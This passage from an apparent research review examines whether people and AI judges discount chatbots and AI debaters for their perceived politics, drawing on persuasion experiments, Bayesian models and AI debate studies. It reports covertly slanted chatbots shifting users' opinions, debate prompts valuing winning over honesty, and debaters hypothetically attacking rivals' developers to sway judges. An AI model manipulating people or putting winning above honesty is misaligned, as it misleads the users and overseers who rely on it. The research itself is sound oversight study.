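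The transcripts are better evidence against a large discount. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how far each message agreed with the statement under discussion, without telling it which label the writer had seen. The two groups moved by the same amount between the first and last rounds, and the result passed an equivalence test with narrower bounds of 0.20. However, the ratings only modestly matched people's own reports of changing their minds. The comparison also starts from each person's first reply, so it would miss any resistance that was already present then and stayed constant.

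### Slanted answers without a warning

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used no label and changed only what the model wrote. They gave 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but nobody told them it might be biased.

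In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favourable to the conservative topics than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot became less favourable to those topics.

The liberal chatbot did not increase support for liberal topics in either party. Fisher and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because the neutral chatbot had already moved both groups in the liberal direction. A model can therefore influence opinion even when it isn't instructed to take a side.

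In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, then asked the chatbot for feedback and revised their budget. The average changes, in percentage points, were largest for people whose chatbot leaned towards the other party:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
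| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All but the last of these changes were clearly different from zero.

When Fisher and colleagues asked participants after the conversation, 54% of those with a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions shifted about as much as those of participants who had not noticed the slant. But only about 100 people noticed, divided between two parties and two directions of slant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of noticing. Being persuaded might also have changed how biased the chatbot seemed by the time participants were asked.

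The participants had good reasons to listen even to a chatbot they thought was biased, because they knew little about the topics and their parties had probably not told them what to think. About 81% began the first task by asking what the topic was, and 48% asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget. They were asking for help, which is very different from defending a belief about immigration or taxes against someone who wants to change it.

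The results agree with those of He and colleagues, whose slanted fact-checking chatbots also influenced people on the other side when nobody warned them.

### The belief that machines are objective

People may also listen to slanted chatbots because they assume a machine has no politics. Communication researchers call this the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people credit a source with qualities they associate with machines, such as objectivity. If people rely on it, they should see less bias in a news story when they think an algorithm wrote it.

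T. F. Waddell (2019) compared readers' ratings of news attributed to an algorithm with their ratings of news attributed to a person. According to *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), that experiment and a later one on fact-checks showed that partisan Republicans saw less bias in material credited to AI.

Ballot and colleagues expected the same advantage in their experiment but found the opposite. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each of them to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. One group knew they were talking to an AI. Another thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes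 to make this believable.

Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale with the AI label and about 13 with the human label. People also rated the AI as half a standard deviation less neutral than the supposed human. Within the AI group, those who trusted machines more than people saw the chatbot as more neutral and changed their minds more. The machine heuristic may therefore describe some people well, but not the average person.

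This result depends partly on the researchers' decision to exclude 87 people who suspected that the "human" was an AI. The people who remained in that group may have been more trusting in general. The researchers found no differences in age, education or initial belief, but they did not measure how trusting people were.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and the others that they were talking to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels.

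The expert label did not convince everyone. At the end, 45% of the people who saw it clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result, which makes it less likely that exclusions alone explain Ballot and colleagues' finding. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health topics, and that attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative in the meantime.

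Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of over 518,000 in favour of no effect. The figure is so large partly because it compares a model containing the label, the chatbot's tone and all their interactions with one that omits these six terms. If the evidence were spread evenly, each term would contribute a factor of about 9, which is similar to Liu and colleagues' figures.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message carried an AI label, a human-expert label or no label. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points, and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8. A 28%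 loss would have been 2.7 points, so the experiment rules out a loss that large from the AI label.

Gallegos and colleagues found that people do not automatically discount an argument because a machine wrote it. But the study deliberately used policies that were not polarised, and its label did not mention a party. People could still discount an argument from a machine they think is working for their opponents.

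### Why a partisan warning might work where other labels fail

DiGiuseppe and Robison told people which way ChatGPT might lean, whereas Liu and colleagues told them only where a company was based. To discount ZhengheAI's argument, participants had to infer that a Chinese company might slant its product and work out how that slant would affect a discussion of social media.

People might expect a Chinese company to defend government surveillance, so a motive is easier to imagine on that topic than on social media. The evidence for no difference was also weaker for surveillance, with a Bayes factor of 3.5 compared with 14.1 for social media. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Chinese label could matter more on subjects where the two countries' interests conflict, such as trade or Taiwan.

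Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them does not seem to have the same effect as telling them it is on the other side. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) warned some participants that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, and described the conversation to others as a debate. Belief fell by 9.1 points after the warning, 11.9 points in the "debate" and 10.9 points in the standard version. Neither difference from the standard version was significant, but each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so a 28% loss would probably have gone unnoticed.

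Liu and colleagues also suggest that Americans are more hostile to the other party than to a distant rival country. That is plausible, although DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings were not detectably more effective on people who were more hostile to the other party.

The studies also differ in how familiar their subjects were. Most people had heard of ChatGPT, and the strong warning gave them facts about a real chief executive. Liu and colleagues invented both of their companies, so participants had no prior knowledge of either one. The description of ZhengheAI was also full of praise, which could have offset some of the suspicion its nationality caused. An unflattering description of a real Chinese developer might have had a different effect.

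The topic could matter too. Most people can compare a chatbot's argument about social media with their own experience. Few can check a claim about how trade deficits affect national wealth, so they have to rely more on whoever is making it. If that is right, a warning about the source should weaken an argument about economics more than one about social media, even if both sources seem equally partisan.

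### When trust falls but persuasion does not

Costello and colleagues' data suggest that a modest loss of trust would only slightly reduce a chatbot's persuasive effect. They combined three experiments in which 2,594 people rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before talking to a chatbot. For each extra point of trust, the conversation reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 2.1 points more. Among people with low trust, it still reduced belief by 10.7 points. If this relationship were causal, a label that lowered trust by half a point would shrink the reduction in belief by about one point.

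The content of the messages made a much bigger difference. When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

People who read a bare headline have no argument to judge, so a label can affect their ratings more. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubted labeled headlines even when they were true or written by humans. In *The nudging effect of AIGC labeling on users' perceptions of automated news*, an AI label also made news seem less trustworthy. Neither result shows how much the label would matter after three rounds of discussion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)* describes an experiment closer to that situation. Revealing that an AI had written some advice made the source seem less competent but did not change whether people intended to use the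 advice.

Stated trust can also understate a loss of persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning lowered general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations but detectably reduced persuasion, whereas the Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations without detectably reducing persuasion.

The kind of doubt that a label raises may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' participants doubted that a Chinese model was honest or cared about them, but they thought it was just as competent, and after the conversation they did not rate it as detectably less objective. The out-party warning instead gave people a reason to think the argument itself was skewed. On this account, a label lowers trust without lowering persuasion when people can distrust the developer and still think the argument is sound. No experiment has yet tested this by raising both kinds of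 doubt about the same model.

Liu and colleagues add that GPT-4o was polite and cooperative throughout. If a chatbot made false claims or pressured people, they might start to wonder who built it and why, and a label they had ignored could begin to matter.

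## When is it reasonable to discount a speaker for its slant?

It is reasonable to discount a speaker when the listener cannot check its claim and its slant would lead it to make that claim whether or not it was true. By the same reasoning, a claim that goes against the speaker's slant deserves extra weight. Slant is a bad reason to reject an argument that the listener can check for herself.

### How a known slant changes the weight of advice

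*The value of biased information*, by political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), studies how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Rational here means *Bayesian*. The decision maker starts with a probability for each possible answer, then revises these probabilities according to how likely the adviser was to say what he said if each answer were right.

Suppose a listener thinks that two answers, A and B, are equally likely, and her adviser leans towards A. He says "A" 95% of the time when A is right and 60% of the time when B is right. If he says "A", the probability that A is right becomes

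0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

If he says "B", which he does 5% of the time when A is right and 40% of the time when B is right, the probability that B is right becomes

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89

If an adviser had no slant but the same overall accuracy, 67.5%, the listener would be 67.5% confident in whichever answer he gave. The slant therefore makes the adviser's word weaker evidence for one answer and stronger evidence for the other.

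If an adviser says "A" much more often than "B", the listener should expect their opinion to make many small moves towards A and a few large moves towards B, which average out to zero. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* makes the same point about car adverts: people who expect an advert to raise their opinion of the car are biased, unless they also lower it when the company doesn't advertise. Similarly, a listener who gives less weight to a left-leaning speaker's left-leaning claims should give more weight to its right-leaning ones.

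A slanted adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. Suppose a listener starts out 80% confident in A, which is odds of 4 to 1. An adviser who leans towards A is eight times as likely to say "B" when B is right (40%) as when A is right (5%). If he says "B", her odds become 4 to 8, and she switches to B. A neutral adviser is only about twice as likely to say "B" when B is right, so hearing it from him leaves her 66% confident in A, and she would choose A whatever he said.

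This is why Calvert concluded that a rational person should sometimes seek out advisers who share her leanings. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the dangers of a proposal. For example, a general known for favouring military action might advise against an attack.

In this model, the discount depends on the speaker's slant, not on the listener's party. A Republican and a Democrat who agree on how often the speaker errs in each direction should revise their odds by the same factor. A speaker's membership in the opposing party is a reason to discount it only if that membership is evidence about the speaker's errors.

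The example also assumes that the adviser's habits are fixed, but real advisers may change what they say to suit the listener. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) describes a leader who chooses between an aligned adviser who knows less and a more biased one who knows more. The leader may first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but eventually replaces the informed one if that adviser's bias grows large enough.

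### Evidence from newspaper endorsements

Newspaper endorsements are a good place to look for this kind of discounting because many readers know which way their paper leans. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) found that endorsements persuaded readers, but less so when they matched the paper's slant.

The data came from surveys that polled hundreds of Americans each day in the run-up to the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. The sample contained 32,014 people, who between them read 166 newspapers in 2000 and 212 in 2004. About 12% answered after their paper had published its endorsement.

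Chiang and Knight first estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democrat, using its owner and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. They then compared the voting intentions of people surveyed before and after it, allowing for differences between papers, dates and types of reader. The earlier working paper by Knight and Chiang (2008), also titled *Media Bias and Influence*, gives estimates for individual papers in 2000, including these four:

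| Newspaper | Predicted chance of endorsing Gore | Actual endorsement | Readers won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |

These four effects are not separate measurements. In the model, each paper receives information about the candidates and endorses the Democrat if the information passes a threshold *p*, which is lower for left-leaning papers. The credibility of a Democratic endorsement is then

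φ(*p*) / (1 − Φ(*p*))

where φ(*p*) is the height of a standard bell curve at *p* and Φ(*p*) is the share of the curve below it. This gives about 0.2 for the New York Times and 1.1 for the Denver Post. Knight and Chiang multiplied every paper's credibility by the same estimated effect, 2.9 percentage points. The sixfold gap between the two papers therefore comes largely from the formula.

A better test is whether credibility still predicts readers' votes when the model also includes an endorsement effect that is the same for every newspaper. It did, with an estimated effect of 5.5 points (standard error 2.6), while the uniform endorsement effect was −2.0 points (standard error 1.7), which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that readers took the newspaper's slant into account.

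The result is not very robust, however. Credibility had a clear effect in 2004 but not in 2000, the year of the examples in the table. The revised draft, *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2009), adds an analysis that allows readers of different kinds of newspaper to diverge over the campaign for other reasons, and in that analysis the effect is no longer statistically significant. The effect was strongest among moderates, who had the least reason to have already made up their minds.

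People do not always follow a report that goes against the speaker's slant. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, asked 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn after consulting a "Blue Expert" or a "Red Expert". Some experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the others always named their own colour. A Blue Expert who said "red" was therefore certain to be right, but participants who heard this still guessed blue at least 14.5% of the time.

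Participants generally reacted too strongly to advice that matched an expert's bias and too weakly to advice that went against it. The task was about coloured balls, so party loyalty can't explain these mistakes. If people make similar mistakes about political speakers, they will give too little credit to a speaker that concedes a point against its own side.

### Testimony and argument

The Bayesian example is about *testimony*, a claim that the listener accepts because she trusts the speaker. The adviser says "A" without giving reasons, so she can judge the claim only by his reliability. An *argument* includes reasons that she can assess for herself.

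Suppose a speaker opposes rent control and says that a landlord who can't raise the rent will spend less on repairs because he can't recover the cost. A listener can judge this argument herself. She might object that the landlord would still want to protect the building's value, and that objection is equally strong whoever made the argument. If the speaker adds that the city lost a tenth of its rental flats within a year of rent control, she can't check this during the conversation, so she has to decide how far to trust him.

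It would be a mistake to reject the point about repairs because the speaker is a conservative. Once a listener has checked an argument, the speaker's slant has no further bearing on whether it is sound, just as a person who has worked out that 17 × 6 is 102 learns nothing more about the answer from finding out who told her. It is reasonable for a listener to look harder for flaws in an argument from a slanted source, but not to reject it after looking and finding none.

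The figure about flats is different, because a speaker who opposes rent control may have chosen the most alarming study or repeated a number without checking it. The listener can reasonably give the figure less weight until she finds it in another source.

She can also reasonably suspect that he has left things out. If there are five good points on each side of the rent-control question and he makes only the five against it, she should accept them, but she should not conclude that there is no case for rent control. However, if a determined opponent with plenty of time can find only two weak points, the case against rent control is probably weaker than she thought.

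Many arguments rest partly on testimony. A listener who can follow only some steps of a long technical argument has to take the rest on trust, and an economic argument usually depends on figures. Few people check a chatbot's figures during a conversation, so some of its persuasive power depends on trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison's out-party warnings may therefore have reduced persuasion partly by prompting reasonable caution about facts and partly by prompting unreasonable rejection of arguments.

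### When someone else chooses the speaker's side

A speaker's choice of side carries information only if the speaker could have chosen differently. Suppose a teacher tosses a coin and tells a student to argue for A. The student will say "A" 100% of the time if A is right and 100% of the time if B is right. From even odds, the probability that A is right is then

1.00 / (1.00 + 1.00) = 0.50

The listener should be exactly as unsure as before. The student's politics don't change this, since a student with the opposite views would have said "A" too.

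*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) presents a model, based on Calvert's, in which an adviser knows whether a project will turn out well and recommends for or against it. An adviser who would want the project however badly it turned out will always recommend it, so the policy maker learns nothing from his recommendation. The policy maker should ignore it, but should not treat it as evidence against the project.

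The listener also should not give the student extra credit for arguing against his own politics. A surprising recommendation is informative in Calvert's kind of case because the adviser chose it.

A student whose side in a debate was chosen by coin toss can still say informative things in support of it. His arguments may be bad, his figures may be wrong, and he will leave out points for the other side. His politics could also affect how hard he looks for good arguments. But a listener who knows about the coin toss should expect omissions from any speaker in his position, whatever the speaker's politics.

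A listener who doesn't know that a speaker's side was assigned can reasonably treat it as the speaker's own choice. DiGiuseppe and Robison's respondents, for example, had no way of knowing that the chatbot's side was fixed. In AI debate, an experimenter can tell the judge how the debaters got their sides.

### Why observers find it hard to judge a discount

When a listener discounts a speaker, an observer usually can't tell whether she is being careful or protecting her party. In the first example, a Bayesian listener who heard "A" became 61% confident in it. A Republican who hears the same report might become only 55% confident. She may want B to be right, or she may believe that the adviser says "A" 78% of the time when B is right, which would make 55% the correct answer.

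*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves that for any person whose wishes influence her beliefs, there is a purely Bayesian person with different starting beliefs who would respond identically to every piece of evidence. Comparing how Republicans and Democrats react to the same message therefore can't show whether anyone is engaging in motivated reasoning, since different starting beliefs could always explain the same reactions.

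People's wishes can also influence what they believe about a source. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) models someone who wants to think well of a politician and may therefore come to see a critical newspaper as biased. Discounting its criticism then follows logically from her opinion of the newspaper, but that opinion came from her loyalty to the politician.

Experimenters have found that negative information about a candidate sometimes makes supporters like the candidate more. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, show that this seemingly irrational response can occur in a model of rational voters who know that the source is hostile. For instance, a supporter might reason that an opponent would have used the worst story available, so if this is the worst, the candidate must be fairly clean.

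Transcripts don't settle the matter either, since careful people and loyal partisans may both argue back.

### Tests that could separate the two

A useful test has to remove the differences in starting beliefs that make motivated reasoning look Bayesian. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, did this by asking people about political facts and finding the median of each person's beliefs, the value they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them either that the truth was above their median or that it was below, and they judged whether the source was reliable.

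A Bayesian learns nothing about a source's reliability when it tells her that the true answer to a question is above or below her median estimate. She considers the two equally likely, so a source that always tells the truth and one that always says the opposite would each have a 50% chance of saying "above". People who trust the source more when its message suits their party are therefore showing motivated reasoning. Thaler found this pattern on seven subjects, including immigration, crime and climate change.

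His result shows that party loyalty does distort judgments of sources, but not how much of any particular discount it explains. Comparing people's answers with the correct Bayesian answer wouldn't measure that share either, because the urn experiment shows that people make mistakes without any political motive. *Bayesian or biased?* found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to an unbiased Bayesian benchmark on political questions, so poor reasoning may explain some of the errors that look partisan.

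Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a clean experiment has to change people's motivation itself, which earlier ones had not managed to do. To test reactions to a slanted adviser, researchers could give everyone his track record, such as the 95% and 60% in the first example, and randomly describe him as a member of the listener's own party or the other one. Anyone who accepts the track record already knows how often he errs in each direction, so his party should make no difference. If listeners changed their views less after hearing the adviser from the other party, whether he said "A" or "B", loyalty would be the more likely explanation.

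Some participants might not believe the adviser's track record, so the researchers would also need to ask them how often they thought he was wrong. Asking both before and after he gave his advice would show whether participants changed their opinion of him because they disliked what he said.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment contains a rough version of this test. A Republican who has been warned that ChatGPT leans left should discount its argument that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, but give extra weight to its argument against rent control, which a left-leaning speaker would be expected to support. The warnings reduced persuasion in both kinds of case. That is more like a general distrust of the out-party than the discount in Calvert's kind of model, although the experiment could not rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of case. Some respondents may also have taken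 the warning to mean that ChatGPT was unreliable in general, in which case discounting everything it said would have been reasonable.

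## Would judges discount AI debaters for their perceived politics?

Judges would probably discount AI debaters if they knew who built them and already had a firm view of that company's politics. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which people judge the same AI debate under different developers' names or party labels. The closest evidence comes from debate experiments that kept politics out and from persuasion experiments with only one speaker.

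This gap exists partly because researchers want to score their judges' accuracy, and political questions often have no established correct answer. Carro and colleagues left politically polarised topics out of their 2026 study for that reason, and plan a separate study of them that would measure bias and fairness instead. So far, debate researchers have mostly avoided the questions on which a political discount is most likely.

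### What human judges knew about the debaters

Rahman and colleagues mention no model or developer name in their description of the screens judges saw in the COVID-19 experiment. Judges first rated their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, so some may have guessed a well-known chatbot was arguing. But they had no reason to think the two sides came from different companies.

The judges may still have found political cues in the debaters' references. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters a pool of web pages, ranging from academic papers and mainstream news to alternative outlets, and told them to give the address of any page they used. The pool included accurate pages that supported the true answer and misleading pages that supported the false one. A judge who distrusted one kind of outlet could have discounted a debater for citing it, even without knowing who built the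 debater.

In the 2026 study, judges read an exchange between "Debater 1" and "Debater 2", with a line above it identifying the statement each supported. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both parts. The ten topics included supersonic aircraft, images of black holes, and planets outside the solar system, on which neither major American party has a well-known position.

These experiments therefore show how people judge AI debates when they have little reason to think about politics. They provide a baseline for estimating how much harm a discount would do.

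### How debate and consultancy changed people's answers

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge marked a claim true or false before and after a debate or a consultancy. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' prior belief | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
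|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After debate, mainstream judges and sceptics were almost equally accurate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

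Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy because they followed consultants who were wrong. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of those judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics in the same position. Across both groups, consultants who disagreed with the judge persuaded about 62 judges to drop a wrong answer and about 71 to drop a right one.

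Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection may both have improved the debate results, which weakens the comparison between consultancy and debate. The accuracy gain within the debates does not depend on that comparison.

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each person only one session. They divided 507 participants among five set-ups. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged its claim, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) before the debate to 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet the group's average confidence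 rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Judges' starting beliefs still mattered after the debate. Judges who began with the correct general belief about the topic rose from 62% to 70%, and those who began with the wrong one rose from 20% to 44%. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Suspicion makes people less willing to change their answers. The effect on accuracy depends on how many of those changes would have been corrections. If about half are mistakes, as in consultancy, making fewer changes does little harm to overall accuracy. In the 2026 debates, 19 of the 23 changes were corrections, so a discount that kept judges from changing their answers would mostly have left wrong answers in place.

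DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong out-party warning cut complete reversals of opinion by about 36%. If a discount for perceived politics had prevented the same share of switches in the 2026 debates, the net gain would have fallen from 15 people to about 10, and final accuracy from 58% to about 52%. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that a warning about one chatbot works the same way on a judge reading two.

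### How a discount can change the winner

A simple sum shows when a discount would change an individual verdict. Put the judge's opinion and the debaters' arguments on one scale, where positive numbers favour Debater A and negative ones favour Debater B. Suppose the judge starts at −0.6, leaning towards B. A's arguments are worth 1.5 and B's are worth 0.8. The judge picks A if

−0.6 + 1.5*a* − 0.8*b*

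is above zero, where *a* and *b* are the shares of each debater's weight that she keeps. With no discount, both are 1. A discount of 28% lowers a share to 0.72.

| Discount | Sum | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 + 1.5 − 0.8 | +0.1 | A |
| 28% off both debaters | −0.6 + 1.08 − 0.58 | −0.1 | B |
| 28% off A alone | −0.6 + 1.08 − 0.8 | −0.3 | B |

An equal discount on both debaters does not cancel out, because the judge applies it to their arguments but not to her own opinion. A's lead on the arguments shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5, which is no longer enough to overcome the judge's lean of 0.6.

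After an equal discount, a judge with no initial lean would still pick A, because 0.5 is above zero. So would a judge who already leaned towards A. An equal discount changes the winner only when the judge initially leans against the side with the better arguments, and those are the judges debate is supposed to help.

In this example, an equal discount on both debaters has to be larger than 14% to change the winner, while a discount on A alone only has to be larger than 7%. The threshold is lower for A alone because B's arguments keep their full weight.

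A second debater reduces the effect of the discount. If A were a lone consultant making the same arguments, a 28% discount would lower the judge's total by 0.42. With B present and also discounted, the total falls by only 0.2, because the discount on B's arguments offsets part of the discount on A's.

If the numbers are treated as log odds, the sum becomes a Bayesian calculation. The judge starts 35% confident in A and finishes 52% confident with no discount, 48% with an equal discount on both debaters, and 42% with a discount on A alone. These small shifts in confidence change the winner because the invented numbers describe a close debate. If A's arguments were worth 2.5, none of these discounts would change the winner.

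The 28% also comes from a setting other than debate. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about a single chatbot, which is closer to consultancy, and measured agreement with a misconception on a scale from 0 to 4. A company name at the top of a transcript is a much weaker signal than that warning. Nobody has measured how large the discount would be in a debate, or whether judges apply it evenly to everything a debater writes.

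### One model on both sides

When one model argues both sides under one name, a judge who distrusts its developer has the same reason to discount both debaters. The middle row of the table covers this case, where the harm comes from the judge falling back on what she already thought.

For example, suppose a sceptic doubts that a COVID-19 vaccine is safe, and the debater defending the vaccine has the better evidence. If she thinks both debaters are left-wing, she may discount both and keep her original answer. An experimenter who saw only her verdict could not tell that the debaters' perceived politics had caused it.

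Distrust might also be useful. The people whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned most strongly wrote more and argued more. A judge who distrusted the debaters would look for objections to both cases, and each debater would supply objections to the other's. These objections could make her read more carefully, but they could also give her ready-made reasons to reject whichever side she disliked.

### One side that matches the model's reputation

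Now suppose the judge thinks of ChatGPT as left-wing, and two copies of ChatGPT debate rent control. A argues for it, which fits ChatGPT's reputation, and B argues against it. The judge may discount only A, because a left-wing model would be expected to support rent control whatever the evidence. The last row of the table shows this case, in which B wins by a clear margin.

Discounting a debater for its perceived politics would be a mistake if a coin toss had decided the sides, but the judge may not know about the toss. In a line above the debate, Carro and colleagues told judges which statement each debater favoured, and a judge could easily take that as the debater's own view.

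The judge may also give B extra credit for appearing to argue against its own politics, although B did not choose its side. If she takes 28% off A's arguments and adds 28% to B's, the sum falls to −0.5.

### Two developers with opposite reputations

The discount could divide judges most when the debaters come from two named companies with opposite reputations. Suppose one debater is Claude, from the company that Donald Trump called "radical left", and the other is Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Suppose also that Republicans discount Claude's arguments by 28% and Democrats discount Grok's by 28%. A still argues for rent control, a Republican judge leans against it by 0.6, and a Democratic judge leans towards it by 0.6.

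| Labels on the debaters | Republican judge | Democratic judge | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | +1.30 | 1.20 |
| Claude for rent control, Grok against | −0.32 | +1.52 | 1.84 |
| Grok for rent control, Claude against | +0.32 | +0.88 | 0.56 |

When each model argues the side that fits its company's reputation, the labels push the two judges further apart, and the Republican changes her verdict. When the models swap sides, the labels bring the judges closer together, because the Republican discounts the case against rent control when Claude makes it and the Democrat discounts the case for it when Grok does. Both judges now pick A, but the labels have changed how firmly they do so, for reasons unrelated to housing.

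The figures in this table are probably too large for most people. Many have no opinion of the companies, and Liu and colleagues' Chinese label had no detectable effect on persuasion.

Debaters could make the names matter more, since each gains from whatever hurts the other. Grok could tell the judge that Claude's developer is in a dispute with a Republican administration, and Claude could bring up Musk's politics. A judge to whom the names had meant nothing would then hear something like DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning from an opponent. In the debates of Rahman and colleagues, the prompts told the AI systems that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. Even so, the most common tactic was to present conflicting evidence, which two AI raters both found in about two-thirds of cases, and emotional appeals were rare. But both debaters were GPT-4o, so attacking the opponent's developer would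 have hurt the attacker just as much.

### Do AI judges react to names?

Many debate researchers use AI models as judges. AI raters respond to names, sometimes in ways that people would not, so an AI judge may not be immune to party loyalty.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. In one condition, the models saw no source. In the others, the researchers attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified AI model, or to one of the four models by name.

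When statements had no named source, each model agreed with every other model's statements more than 90% of the time on average. All four models gave lower ratings when a statement was credited to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by about 3, while Mistral's fell by 4.5, which could have been chance.

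One statement in favour of Taiwan's independence suggests a possible explanation. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. A Bayesian would treat a statement against the speaker's expected side as stronger evidence, but DeepSeek counted the mismatch against the statement.

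An AI judge with that habit would mark down any debater that argued out of character. If a coin toss decided the sides, a debater labelled "Grok" would have to argue for rent control in about half of its debates on the subject, and the judge might penalise it for not sounding like Grok. A human partisan would be more likely to do the opposite and distrust a debater that fitted its reputation.

Developers' names also had some effect. Grok 2 agreed less with statements on politics and international relations when they were attributed to DeepSeek, even falsely. This is the closest result to a discount between named developers. But Germani and Spitale asked models how much they agreed with single statements, whereas a debate judge has to choose between two cases. They also used no party labels. In Loi's test, which did use political groups' names, the effect depended on the argument.

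### Do AI judges favour their own writing?

An AI judge may also come from the same model family as one of the debaters. If it prefers its own writing style, it could favour that debater without seeing any names. Carro and colleagues' 2025 study of debaters' own beliefs cites earlier work in which models acting as judges preferred their own output.

Germani and Spitale found that models had only small preferences for their own statements. When no source was shown, Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with those of other models. Grok 2 showed no such preference overall, and it rated its own statements lowest on how to organise healthcare.

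Three of the four models lowered their ratings of a statement when the researchers told them they had written it, even if another model had written it. The fourth, o3-mini, raised its ratings slightly. The label experiment described earlier suggests the opposite pattern, since Claude's texts did far better under Claude's name than under Gemini's. The two sets of raters did different tasks, so there may be no general rule about whether a model favours its own name.

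In the 2025 debates, the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku and the debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 won about half. If the judge favored a fellow Claude model, that bias was too weak to outweigh whatever made o3 persuasive.

### AI judges with beliefs of their own

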